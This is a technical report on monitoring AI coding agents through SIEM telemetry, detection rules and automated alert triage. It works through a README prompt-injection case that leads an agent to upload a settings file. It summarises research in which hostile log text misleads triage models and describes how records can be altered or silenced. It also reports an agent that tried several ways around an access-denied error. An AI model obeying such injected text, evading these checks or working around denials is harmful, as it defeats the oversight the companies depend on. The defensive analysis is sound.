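Elastic acknowledges that the design has limits. The log contains no prompts or model reasoning, so if hostile text misleads the agent, the log records only the agent's actions. A developer with administrator rights on the machine can remove the hook or edit the script. Elastic's Linux workstations receive the hook through Cursor's console, which reaches only clients signed in to the company's account. If a developer uses a personal login on one of these machines, Elastic gets no record.

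### Whether to record what developers type

OpenAI's published configuration for its own staff turns on prompt logging, which gives its triage agent the developer's original request. Elastic records metadata such as commands, file paths and tool names, but not prompts, replies or file contents.

The earlier README example shows what the prompts add. Suppose EDR reports that a developer's laptop has uploaded a settings file to an unfamiliar address. A log like Elastic's shows that the agent read a README, read the settings file and then ran the upload command. This order suggests prompt injection, but the developer might have asked for the upload. If the log also contains the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", the analyst can largely rule out such a request without contacting the developer.

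The README's text reached the model as a tool result, so the prompt doesn't show whether the agent followed the README or decided on its own to upload. The analyst needs the tool results, either from Anthropic's transcript or from telemetry with file contents turned on. Even these don't fully explain the agent's decision, because Anthropic removes the model's hidden reasoning from both the transcripts and the raw requests.

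Prompts can also show what a developer didn't understand, which approaches failed and how often the developer needed help, and a manager could use them to compare staff. Elastic regards even its metadata as sensitive, and compares it with DNS logs, which record the sites a computer looks up. It removed general security roles' access to the agent fields and gave full access only to the small team that runs the system.

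Before the rollout, Elastic also published an internal page that explained what it would collect, who could search it and why. Elastic says nobody objected to the principle. That is the security team's own account, but a promise not to read conversations plausibly made agreement easier. OpenAI's article explains the benefits of prompt logging but doesn't discuss how staff responded to it.

Both kinds of log can collect secrets. A developer may paste a password into a prompt, and an agent may include a token in a command. Leaving out prompts doesn't keep the token out of Elastic's log, because that log contains the command line. Anthropic warns that tool arguments may contain sensitive values, and it does not mask credentials in its transcripts.

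Error messages are a less obvious source of leaks. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork's telemetry includes API error messages regardless of the content settings, and these can repeat part of the request. A secret that one developer could read may then be visible to every analyst with access to the log. Companies can filter telemetry for known patterns before storing it, but they should replace any working password that gets through.

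Elastic also stores Cursor's original description of each event alongside the fields it extracts, so new information isn't lost when Cursor changes the format. If Cursor later adds a field containing prompt text, the log could start collecting prompts without anyone at Elastic deciding that it should. A company that promises to collect only metadata should use a list of permitted fields and check the stored descriptions too.

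Where the provider's logs cover a session, a company can reasonably compromise by keeping the commands and approval decisions in the SIEM and retrieving the transcript only for an investigation. Most analysts then never see a prompt, although the provider still stores it. Anthropic recommends its compliance logs for session content. This option isn't available for sessions that use API keys, so the company has to log those prompts itself or investigate without them.

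### Who can stop or alter the record

Elastic's log file on each machine is readable only by its owner, but on macOS the owner can also change it before Elastic collects it. The agent runs under the same account, so it may be able to change the file too unless a sandbox prevents it. Anthropic says Claude Code stores its session transcripts in plain text on the developer's machine, so they have a similar weakness. Investigators should therefore prefer copies that left the machine soon after the event.

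A developer may also be able to stop the records from being sent. If an administrator sets the destination of Claude Code's telemetry in managed settings, Claude Code removes any conflicting destinations the developer has set. But a developer, or a settings file in a project's repository, can still switch off a whole type of telemetry unless the administrator locks that setting too. If a company locks only the destination, one such file could stop the logs from everyone who works on that project.

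Records also disappear by accident. Some companies use a script to supply the credentials for their telemetry collector, and if the script fails, Claude Code's exports fail until someone fixes it. Anthropic's *Monitoring* says that Cowork's telemetry silently disappears if the company restricts network access and hasn't allowed the collector's address.

Elastic describes its log as tamper-evident across all its machines, but not tamper-proof. If a machine stays active but its agent events stop, the security team treats that as a signal. Elastic, too, recommends a separate inventory for machines that have never sent anything.

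Providers' logs are harder for a developer or an agent to alter because the provider writes them on its own servers. OpenAI describes its compliance log files as immutable. When a laptop sends conversation history, Anthropic marks the model replies in it that don't match any reply Anthropic captured. An investigator shouldn't assume that the model wrote the marked replies.

Some of these records are still easy to delete. When somebody deletes a Slack channel, Anthropic deletes the channel's Claude Tag transcripts, so a company that needs them has to export them first.

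### How long the evidence lasts

Suppose an agent exposes a key on 1 July and the company finds out on 1 October, 92 days later. By default, Claude Code will normally have deleted the transcript on the laptop after 30 days. OpenAI keeps its Codex audit logs for up to 30 days, so those will be gone too. GitHub keeps audit events for 180 days, and Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years. Exported telemetry lasts as long as the company chooses to store it.

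A company that relies on OpenAI's logs therefore has to export them at least every 30 days. It should also review the longest retention period, because six years is a long time to store prompts and unmasked passwords. Administrators can change the retention period for Anthropic's transcripts, but lengthening it doesn't restore expired content. Anthropic applies the limit to each request separately, so a session that continues for weeks loses its beginning first, which usually contains the developer's original instructions.

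Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, but only while it is running, so old transcripts remain on a laptop that nobody uses. It reports each clean-up in a retention_sweep event, which includes the number of transcripts deleted or the reason it skipped the clean-up. An auditor can use these events to check whether transcripts are being deleted on the company's schedule.

### When the format changes

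Software updates can change what a log contains even if the company keeps the same settings. Some older versions of Claude Desktop send the text of Cowork prompts if no policy is set, while current versions send only metadata. Two employees with the same configuration but different versions may therefore produce different records.

A bug fix can also undermine a privacy measure. Some log stores lost the text of Claude Code prompts because the field names "prompt" and "prompt.id" conflicted, so Anthropic added a second copy of the text, called "prompt_text", in version 2.1.287. A company that logs prompts but deletes the "prompt" field before storage now keeps the text in "prompt_text" unless it updates its filter.

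Useful evidence can disappear from the audit record within a few releases, as Claude Code's safety_event did. In versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311, this event could record which check refused a call and where the rule came from, such as the company's policy. It could also count the connections that the sandbox's proxy had refused. Anthropic withdrew the event in version 2.1.312, and no setting restores it. Sessions on those versions stop sending it when they next update their feature settings, but sessions that don't fetch these settings, including those on Amazon Bedrock, may continue to send it.

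Anthropic tells customers to use tool_decision events instead, which show that Claude Code refused a call but not always which check refused it. These events also record a decision made before the command ran, so they can't be used to count the connections that the proxy refused afterwards. In the README example, the safety event could have shown that the proxy refused a connection, whereas the tool_decision event may show only that Claude Code accepted the command.

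A company with an alert for the safety event would receive fewer alerts and then almost none, with no error to explain the change, and could easily mistake this for better security. To catch such changes, it can run a few harmless test actions after each update, including one the sandbox should refuse, and confirm that the expected records arrive.

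## Getting agent records into the SIEM and writing detection rules

Anthropic says Claude Code sends only a raw stream of events and leaves baselines, correlation between sessions and alerts to the customer's SIEM or other monitoring software. A company that turns on telemetry therefore gets no warnings until its own staff or a security vendor writes rules. Anthropic suggests alerts for cost spikes, unusual token use and users with very many sessions. These might reveal a stolen account, but they would probably miss an agent misled into uploading one settings file, because that costs almost nothing.

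### One command on its way to the SIEM

Suppose an agent runs "npm test" on a laptop and the command takes 4.2 seconds. When it finishes, Claude Code creates a tool_result event. Claude Code sends telemetry at intervals that an administrator can change, so the event may stay on the laptop briefly before it is sent.

The event then goes to a collector, a program that receives telemetry, filters or changes it, and passes it on. Niemi, in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, describes the collector that Elastic's security team runs. It accepts events only from senders with the right token, then labels each event for a data stream based on the product that sent it, with one stream for Claude Code and another for Cowork. Unlabeled events go to a general stream, where the team's own field definitions don't apply.

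Niemi's published configuration matches two product names, "claude-code" and "cowork". Anthropic now uses a third, "claude-code-desktop", for local sessions started in the desktop app's Code tab, and tells customers to add it to their filters. A company that copied the configuration unchanged would probably store those sessions in the general stream, where rules written for the Claude Code stream would miss them.

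The collector is also the last place a company can remove data before the SIEM stores it. Anthropic gives an example that deletes prompt text.

For Cursor, the Elastic Agent software already installed on each of Elastic's laptops sends each line of the hook script's log to the SIEM as a separate event. Anthropic's compliance logs usually arrive later, because Elastic's integration polls for new entries every five minutes by default. An analyst who opens a new alert may therefore have the agent's command but not yet the record of the sign-in or new API key that explains it.

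If a laptop is offline for an hour and its records arrive late, a rule that searches the last few minutes by event time will miss everything that happened in that hour. Elastic's published rules for agents search by arrival time instead. Analysts still need the event time to build a timeline, and OpenTelemetry stores it separately from the time the collection system observed the event, according to Elastic's *Field & Attributes Alignment*.

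### Fields that analysts can search

Elasticsearch, the database under Elastic's SIEM, stores OpenTelemetry attributes as keywords by default, which analysts can filter but can't add up or average. Niemi's team redefined costs, durations and token counts as numbers. Claude Code packs commands and MCP server names into a longer JSON string, which made them harder to search, so the team's pipeline parses the string into a searchable copy. If parsing fails, the pipeline ignores the error and stores the event without the copy, and a rule that searches the copy misses the event. Counting the events that have the original string but no copy would reveal these failures.

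Elastic had a similar problem with Cursor. The first version of its hook script recorded the user's identity and Cursor's original description of the event, and left the rest to the SIEM. All the data arrived, but it was nested up to three levels deep, and its location varied by event type. For example, the command was in ai_hooks.raw.command for one type and in ai_hooks.raw.tool_input.command for another. Elastic changed the script to copy the tool name, command, file path and MCP server to the top level of every line, and kept the original description for anything else. Apart from the script itself, this change is the only thing Elastic tells other companies to adopt. It matters even more for detection rules than for dashboards, because a rule that searches only one of the two fields misses events without producing an error.

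A common schema gives the same kind of information the same field name in every source, but vendors don't agree on one. Elastic uses its own Elastic Common Schema (ECS). Datadog converts Anthropic's compliance events to a model based on the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, as Abbu, Piazza and colleagues describe in *Monitor Claude Enterprise activity with Datadog Cloud SIEM*. The SIEM vendor Panther made its own schema for Claude Code, which it describes in *Anthropic Claude Code 원격 측정(베타)*. A rule written for one of these products needs translation before it runs on another.

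Even inside Elastic's products, the same facts can have several names:

| Information | Cursor hook log | Claude Code telemetry, after Niemi's pipeline | Elastic's EDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | ai_hooks.command | tool_parameters_flattened.full_command | process.command_line |
| Person | ai_hooks.email | user.email | user.name, an operating system account |
| Machine | ai_hooks.host | None by default | host.name |
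| Session | ai_hooks.session_id | session.id | None |

Elastic also offers a ready-made integration, described in its *Claude Code*, which maps each event's name to the ECS field `event.action` and puts the details under `claude_code`. A company that switches to it from its own pipeline will probably need to revise its detection rules.

### Matching a command to an EDR record

Niemi joins Claude Code's telemetry to EDR records by time and machine, so an analyst can see the agent's command beside its effects on the computer.

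Suppose the tool_result event for "npm test" is timestamped 10:14:31.0. Claude Code logs this event when the tool finishes and includes the duration, here 4.2 seconds, so the command started at about 10:14:26.8. The analyst searches the laptop's EDR records for a matching process that started at that time. From that process, the analyst follows the identifiers to every program the tests launched, including any that kept running after 10:14:31.

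The search needs the laptop's name, which an administrator has to write out as a custom attribute in each machine's settings file. If the file contains a command to look up the name, Claude Code sends the command's text instead of running it. If any value contains a space, Claude Code omits all the custom attributes from its events and reports no error. A recording hook can also identify the machine by logging its name with the tool_use_id that Claude Code passes to the hook, since the same ID appears in the telemetry.

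Matching records by time and machine can still be ambiguous. If two agents on the same laptop run the same tests at once, both sets of processes fit either agent's records. The two systems' clocks may also differ. When Claude Code reads a file with its built-in tool, no new process starts, so there may be nothing to match. A session in the vendor's cloud leaves no EDR record on the customer's side.

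Claude Code's traces could make the match exact. When tracing is on, Claude Code gives each shell command an environment variable that identifies the tool call, and programs the command starts can inherit it. If an EDR product records environment variables, analysts could search for that value. Tracing is in beta and off by default.

### Matching by process ancestry

In February, Elastic (2026) published a rule that uses EDR data instead of the agent's telemetry. Elastic's EDR gives every process a unique identifier and records the identifiers of its ancestors. Every five minutes, the rule collects the identifiers of known agents from the last nine minutes of records and looks for them among the ancestors of any process that set off an EDR alert. If it finds at least two different detections under the same agent, it raises a critical alert.

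This approach fails if the agent can't be identified, and Elastic's rule relies mainly on a list of program names, such as "claude", "cursor" and "codex". *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules*, from the security vendor Sysdig, lists fields that label system calls with the agent's name and working folder, which would be a better basis for a match. But Sysdig had to work out how to recognise each agent separately. Codex runs as its own program, whereas Google's Gemini CLI runs inside Node, which also runs many other JavaScript tools. The "gemini-cli" entry in Elastic's list may therefore never match a process name.

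The nine-minute window also limits the rule. If an agent starts a background process and then stays idle for ten minutes, the rule no longer has the agent's identifier to compare with a new alert. Process ancestry doesn't reliably separate the agent's commands from those the developer types in Cursor's terminal either.

### Matching an agent to a sign-in

An email address usually links an agent's records to the company's sign-in system. Abbu and colleagues give the example of someone creating an API key shortly after a suspicious sign-in. Either event alone could be harmless, but together they deserve attention. Mooney, in *MCP security risks*, applies the same reasoning to a surge of tool calls from an account with recent failed logins, or with sign-ins from places too far apart to travel between in the time available. Datadog published both articles and sells the SIEM they describe.

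The join fails if the address is missing, as it is by default when Claude Code uses an API key or Amazon Bedrock. It can also fail when one person has two addresses, or when the developer signed in weeks before the session and the rule searches only the last hour.

### Agents that set off rules written for attackers

Companies with EDR software already have some rules that agents trigger. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined one week of June 2026 data from its customers' Windows machines. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocking rules that fired on activity started by agents concerned access to credentials, and 28.8% concerned the execution of programs. Among rules that only record activity, the largest categories were evasion of defences (38.5%) and communication with outside servers (34.0%). Sophos doesn't say how many machines ran agents, so these figures don't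 show how often agents trigger the rules.

Much of the credential activity came from browser automation. One popular set of add-on skills connects an agent to a browser and decrypts saved browser data. Sophos considers the example it examined almost certainly harmless but thinks its rule correctly blocked it, because password thieves do the same thing. In another case, Cursor tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder, which would run it at login, and Sophos could not tell why.

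Sophos did relax one rule, which it wrote more than five years ago to catch a formatting trick in malicious PowerShell commands. Agents now produce similar formatting in ordinary work. These cases suggest that an exception is reasonable if the rule detects how a command is written, but not if it detects an action that would be dangerous whoever performed it.

The security company CrowdStrike also reports a rise in such activity, though accounts of its size differ. According to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike*, AI generates 2.5 signals for every one that a human triggers. CrowdStrike (2026) says that leads triggered by agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by humans, which could be true even if agents still caused a minority of leads. A CrowdStrike executive told reporters that agents had passed humans, so CyberScoop's figure may be right, but the company's published sentence doesn't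 establish it.

Published rules for agents are still at an early stage. Prempti, an open-source tool, checks an agent's tool calls against rules in the format of Falco, a program for detecting suspicious behaviour on running systems. According to Falco's *Introducing Prempti*, the tool can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Falco, says in its own *Introducing Prempti* (2026) that the right default policies "are still being worked out". Companies should expect to adjust any rules they download.

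### What Elastic's developers' agents normally do

Elastic has published a useful baseline of normal agent activity. In the two months after its rollout in May, Elastic recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. That is about 217,000 events a day, or roughly 200 for each machine. Agents read about four files for every shell command, which surprised Elastic's staff, who had expected shell commands to be the most common event. Nearly a fifth of the events came from Cursor's command-line version.

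The 13 million figure counts events, and one action can produce several. Elastic's script records a shell command before it runs and again afterwards, and Cursor can also report it as a completed tool call. A rule should therefore search only one of these event types, or a single command could raise two or three alerts.

### Reads of credential files

Elastic searches its Cursor records for files whose names end in .env or .pem, and for files called "credentials", with or without an extension. It counts the reads by user, machine and file. Alerting on every read would be useless because agents constantly open .env files in ordinary work. In Elastic's example, a machine normally has about four such reads a day, so twenty in an hour, in folders outside the project, would be worth a look. That is 40 times the usual rate, assuming an eight-hour day.

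Such a threshold works for an agent that searches the whole laptop for keys, but it would miss the README attack described earlier, in which the agent reads one settings file inside the project. A company could catch that attack with a rule that alerts when an agent reads a credential file and then, within a few minutes in the same session, runs a command that contacts an address new to the company. For a few files, such as those with production passwords, the company could alert on the first read.

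Elastic's search at first matched any path containing the word "credentials", which brought in project plans and other documents, so Elastic changed it to check only the file name. Elastic also warns that its query language returns at most 1,000 rows unless the analyst raises the limit. A result with exactly 1,000 rows is probably incomplete.

The file path in these records comes from Cursor's file-reading tool. If the agent prints a file with a shell command instead, the path appears in the command field, so the rule has to search there too.

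Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) looks for similar behaviour in EDR records. It covers browser password stores, cloud credentials and shell startup files, but ignores a settings file that many Windows applications store under the same name as one of Chrome's. On Linux it detects only the creation of these files, because reads aren't available yet. The rule's description also mentions private SSH keys, but its query doesn't include their file names. A company that relied on the description would wrongly assume that SSH keys were covered, and a test with a dummy key would reveal the gap.

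### Download and execute

Elastic's search for this pattern finds commands that contain "curl", a common download program, and a pipe into the shells sh or bash. The recommended install command for many developer tools has this form, so harmless matches are routine.

The search text for sh is also loose enough to match a pipe into "shasum", a program that checks whether a downloaded file is intact. The search could therefore flag an agent that verified a download as one that ran it unchecked. Requiring a space or the end of the command after "sh" would remove these matches. The search also covers only one download program, and only downloads that are run by the same command that fetches them, so it works best alongside an EDR rule that tracks processes.

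A company can reduce the remaining alerts by listing the addresses of installers it accepts. Exempting an address is safer than exempting a developer or agent, because an exemption for a developer or agent would still apply when the agent has been misled. The list needs to be narrow, because a site that hosts some accepted installers may also let anyone publish files.

A case from Sophos would test such a rule. Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official site with a tool built into Windows, and Sophos blocked it. Over about ten minutes, the agent tried several variations and then a second built-in tool, which Sophos also blocked. The download was legitimate. Switching tools after a block used to be a fairly good sign of a human attacker, but agents now do it routinely.

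Repeated refusals can still be useful if a rule considers what came next. An agent that is refused five times and gives up needs less attention than one that then succeeds in contacting a new address. The rule requires records of refusals. Docker argues that only the control that refuses an action can record the refusal, and it now streams its agent sandboxes' decisions to customers' SIEMs. Claude Code's tool_decision events can provide these records for calls that Claude Code itself refuses, but not for commands that it allows and the EDR software then blocks.

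### New MCP servers

A rule for new MCP servers keeps a list of those already seen and alerts when a name not on the list appears. Elastic calls this kind of rule "new terms" and uses it in *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain*, which alerts when an agent on macOS contacts an unfamiliar domain.

Before it had hook records, Elastic knew only about the servers that people remembered to mention. It then found more than 300 in two months of records. A new-terms rule with an empty list would have fired for every one, about five times a day on average and probably far more often in the first week. Most alerts would have concerned a developer trying something out. The same server can also appear under two names if two developers configure it differently.

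It therefore makes sense to build the list for a few weeks before turning on alerts, and to send most new names to whoever approves software rather than to the SOC. Claude Code's mcp_server_connection event can help identify the urgent ones because it records whether the server comes from the user's settings or the project's. A server from the project's settings may have arrived with a repository, without the developer looking for it. The event includes the server's name only if tool details are on.

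A company can also detect a new MCP server before the agent uses it. Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* monitors the files that determine which MCP servers and plugins an agent loads. Agents and editors also write to the folders that hold these files, so the rule excludes lock files and several files that GitHub Copilot maintains.

None of this detects a familiar server that changes its behaviour. For that, Mooney recommends watching for changes in a tool's description and for a trusted tool that suddenly uses new parameters or contacts new endpoints. Mooney also suggests searching MCP calls for the punctuation that chains shell commands, since it seldom belongs in a call such as a ticket search. This rule would be useless for shell commands, where the same punctuation is ordinary. How well these rules work depends on the server's logs, which vary widely because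 the protocol leaves logging to each provider.

### When an agent goes quiet

The rules so far depend on records arriving. A rule for silence looks for a machine that is active but whose agent sends nothing, and it needs a second source that the agent's settings don't control:

1. From EDR records, list the machines on which a known agent ran during the last day.
2. From the agent's telemetry or hook log, list the machines that sent at least one event.
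3. Alert on machines that are in the first list and not in the second.

A company needs to know what each agent sends while idle. A developer can type in Cursor's code editor all day without using the agent, so the first list should require a sign of agent activity, such as a command run under the agent's process. Claude Code is easier to check because recent versions send an event about managed settings whenever a session starts, so almost any use should leave a record. If the company hasn't added machine names to these events, it has to compare users instead of machines.

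A machine may send no records for harmless reasons, such as being offline, failing to log in to the collector or running a copy of Cursor that hasn't restarted since the company installed the hook. Waiting a day before alerting avoids many of the alerts for offline laptops. If only one machine stops sending records, the SOC can ask its owner, who may have removed the hook or logged in with a personal account. If 300 stop on the morning after an update, the update has probably broken the export, and the SOC should get one alert instead of 300.

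### How many alerts a day

Elastic doesn't publish the false-positive rates of its searches, but its volume shows how low they have to be. As in the earlier calculation for automatic reviewers, p is the harmful share, here of events, m is the share of those that the rules miss, and f is the share of harmless events that they wrongly flag:

share of alerts that are real = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

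Suppose one event a day is harmful among Elastic's 217,000, and the rules together miss 20% of harmful events. The last column uses Elastic's estimate of 30 minutes to triage an alert by hand.

| False-positive rate f | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 217 | 0.4% | 109 |
| 0.01% | 22 | 3.6% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 2.2 | 27% | 1.5 |

At 0.1%, which would be an excellent rate for many kinds of test, about 14 people would spend all day on alerts from coding agents. One harmful event a day is also a pessimistic assumption for 900 users. With one a month, only about 1.2% of the alerts would be real even in the bottom row. CrowdStrike's proportions are similar on a larger scale. It triaged an average of 14 million leads a day and sent customers about 36,000 alerts in a year, or one for every 142,000 leads.

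Requiring two signals is one way to lower f. If two rules each wrongly flagged 0.1% of events independently, both would flag the same harmless event about once in five days. In practice they aren't independent, because installing one package can involve a download, a new process and an unfamiliar address. Requiring both also misses more harmful events. If each rule catches 80% of them, the pair probably catches about 64%. Elastic's rule based on process ancestry requires two signals and excludes nine noisy or less relevant detections from the count. Three of the nine are specifically about AI tools, including two about access to credentials, so an agent that only steals passwords may not reach the threshold.

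Elastic runs variants of its Cursor searches as saved queries that feed two dashboards. At these volumes, a dashboard is a reasonable place for a search for .env file reads, for example, because analysts can consult the results during an investigation without responding to an alert for every match.

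## Automated triage and response to agent alerts

At Elastic's volume of agent activity, even accurate detection rules can leave analysts with hours of false alerts to triage each day. A triage agent can do most of the reading in minutes. Whether it should also close alerts, or stop a coding agent by itself, depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm its mistakes cause.

### One alert through OpenAI's triage agent

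At OpenAI, the process begins when endpoint software reports that Codex did something unusual. In the README example, the alert might say that a process started by Codex tried to upload a settings file to an unfamiliar address. OpenAI's triage agent then looks in Codex's logs for five things:

1. The original request. "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" gives no reason to upload anything.
2. The tool activity. The coding agent read a README, then the settings file, then ran the upload command.
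3. The approval decisions. These show whether a person or a setting let the command run.
4. The tool results. An excerpt of the README may contain the instruction that the coding agent followed.
5. The network decisions. The proxy either refused the connection or let it through.

The triage agent passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the alert reflects expected behaviour, a benign mistake or something that warrants escalation. The same upload is expected if the developer asked for the file to go to a test server, a mistake if the agent misread which server the developer meant, and a reason to escalate if the instruction came from the README. These categories describe intent more than damage, so a password sent to the wrong server by mistake still needs replacing. The analyst can tell from the network decision how urgently to replace it.

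OpenAI's May 2026 article doesn't report how many alerts the agent handled or how often analysts overruled it. A company that builds a similar agent can measure its accuracy by having analysts judge a random sample of alerts without seeing the agent's analysis. The sample has to include alerts the agent dismissed as harmless. If analysts review 200 of those and find no attacks, the share of attacks among all the alerts it dismissed is probably below 1.5%.

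### What independent tests have found

Published results for model-based triage range from perfect to alarmingly poor, partly because the model does more of the work in some tests than in others. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a triage agent that classified every alert correctly, while a rule-based program missed one attack, but the test used only six alerts, all synthetic.

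*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 135 alerts and 25 longer investigations. Each alert came with the recording of network traffic that the model needed to judge it. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did significantly better than older ones but still had a lot of room for improvement.

In a SOC, the agent has to find its own evidence. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity through a working SIEM and gave five kinds of triage agent the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents all used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and chose their own searches. The simplest agent, which made a few searches and answered in one pass, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst dismissed 70.2%.

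The agents' main weakness was interpreting searches that found nothing. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Asking agents to check their own work made their decisions less accurate. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, the figures were 25 and 132.

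Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that splits the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, and the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The third makes the final decision. It needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it, and can order another round of searches. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

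Those results are less impressive than they look. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. The attacks in the sample were also unusually easy to separate from harmless alerts, because two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms. The diagnosis of why agents dismiss attacks is probably more useful to a SOC than the 3.1% figure.

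Accuracy alone would hide most of these misses. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a study in which false positives approached 99% of alerts. At that rate, an agent that dismissed every alert would be nearly 99% accurate.

### Limiting what the model may close

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested models that could close alerts without human approval. The test used a simulated company based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Before triage, the alerts included 32.7 false positives a day and covered 39 attacks. Two Gemini models cut the false positives to about three a day, but one closed every alert for 12 of the attacks and the other did so for 17, so analysts would not have learned of those attacks.

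Canale's remedy is a fixed policy that runs before the model. The detection system calculates a risk score for each alert from the signals behind it. The policy sends alerts that score 0.9 or more straight to analysts, along with certain rare and severe signals. The model may close any other alert only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9.

In three simulations, the detection system found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on that verdict. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, it lost four attacks. The policy also can't recover attacks that the detection rules never flag. The whole system found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning.

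The confidence requirement works only if the stated confidence reflects how likely the model is to be right. Canale also trained a small triage model that output a confidence of 0.9 for every alert, so the requirement had no effect.

Training can also make a model too willing to close alerts. In one stage, Canale gave the small model 1 point for closing a false positive and took 1 point away for closing an attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, and sending a false positive earned nothing. If p is the probability that an alert is a real attack, the expected scores are:

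- closing the alert: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- sending it to an analyst: 0.5p

Closing therefore scores better whenever p is below 0.4. A SOC that followed this scoring would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, which few security managers would accept. Canale found that this stage made the model close more attacks of types it hadn't seen, though the experiments don't prove that the scoring was the cause. Companies that buy a triage agent could ask the vendor what the agent's training rewarded, or test the agent on attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

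Canale's simulation had cleaner and more complete logs than most companies have, and its attacks came from intruders, insiders and misused services rather than coding agents. On a real set of sign-in logs, the same methods found almost nothing within what an analyst could review in a day. The loss rates may therefore be quite different for agent alerts, but the reason for limiting the model's authority still applies.

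### Hostile text in the evidence

A triage agent reads text that attackers can write. For example, web servers log the URL and browser name that a visitor sends, and an attacker can use either to hold a message for the model that later reads the log.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, put four kinds of hostile text into synthetic logs and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Plain orders to ignore the evidence never changed how the model classified an entry, but false claims of authority made an undefended model label 68% of the malicious entries benign. Summarization was the most vulnerable task. Text that imitated the structure of a finished log distorted 96% of undefended summaries, usually because the model left the attack out or played it down. A check that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these distortions.

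The researchers tried three defences, all of which marked log fields as untrusted data. Marking alone reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases reduced it to 13.2%, and replacing that filter with a restriction to a few fixed answers reduced it to 11.8%. However, false claims of authority succeeded more often when the model was restricted to fixed answers (33%) than with marking alone (15%).

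Canale also let the attacker see the verdict and try again. Of the attacks that the weaker Gemini model had previously caught, the attacker hid 22% on the first try and 56% within eight tries. The attacker did less well against Gemini 4, hiding 17% on the first try and no more by the fourth. The successful texts were plausible explanations, such as a claim that another team had authorised the work. An instruction to treat log fields as data doesn't help much here, because a false explanation can still mislead a model that treats it as data.

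Coding agents make this problem worse in two ways. A README that misleads a coding agent also appears in the tool results, so the triage agent may read the same hostile text while investigating. The coding agent may also unintentionally mislead the triage agent. If it believes the README, it might describe the upload in its own messages as a required diagnostic step.

A company could have the triage agent judge each alert twice. The first time, the agent would read only the developer's request, the commands and the approval decisions. The second time, it would also read the tool results and the coding agent's messages, and could add reasons to escalate but not withdraw any. This would produce more false alarms, since the tool results sometimes explain why the activity was harmless. Pandey and Bhujang suggest a related rule that requires a model to cite the specific fields supporting a benign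 judgement.

The danger is greater if the triage agent can also act. *LogJack* (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and can run commands to fix problems. One open model, Llama 3.3 70B, carried out commands hidden in the logs in 86.2% of trials. Filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft failed to detect the hostile text once it was formatted as a log entry. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. The result is still a good reason to give a triage agent read-only access and leave the response to a separate program with a short list of permitted actions.

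### Sessions that set off no alert

OpenAI also reviews coding sessions that haven't triggered an alert. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking covers all the company's internal coding sessions except for less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including tool calls, their output and the coding model's hidden reasoning, and looks for actions that conflict with the user's intent or company rules. Most customers couldn't copy this exactly, because vendors usually withhold the hidden reasoning.

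The review finishes within 30 minutes of the end of a session. The monitor gives each suspicious case a category and a severity level and alerts the relevant teams, including those that investigate security incidents. People read only the sessions it flags. Because the review happens after the session ends, the monitor can't prevent harm during the session. If an agent deletes something in the first minute of a five-hour session, the deletion may go unreported for more than five hours.

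Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations, roughly seven a day, raised moderate-severity alerts, and many came from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming against its users.

In one flagged case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this. It rewrote them, and similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

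OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, and found others that they hadn't reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many incidents the monitor misses. If there were 200 incidents and employees reported only the 20 most obvious, a monitor that flagged those 20 and 60 others would fit OpenAI's description but still miss 120.

The comparison would measure the monitor's misses only if employees reported a random sample of incidents. They report the ones they notice, and a deleted folder or a strange message is probably easy for a model to notice too. A better test is to plant incidents of known kinds, including subtle ones, and count how many the monitor finds. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on one such test, in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says that the test was easier than real use and that it can't yet measure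 with confidence how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

### Monitoring a sequence of actions

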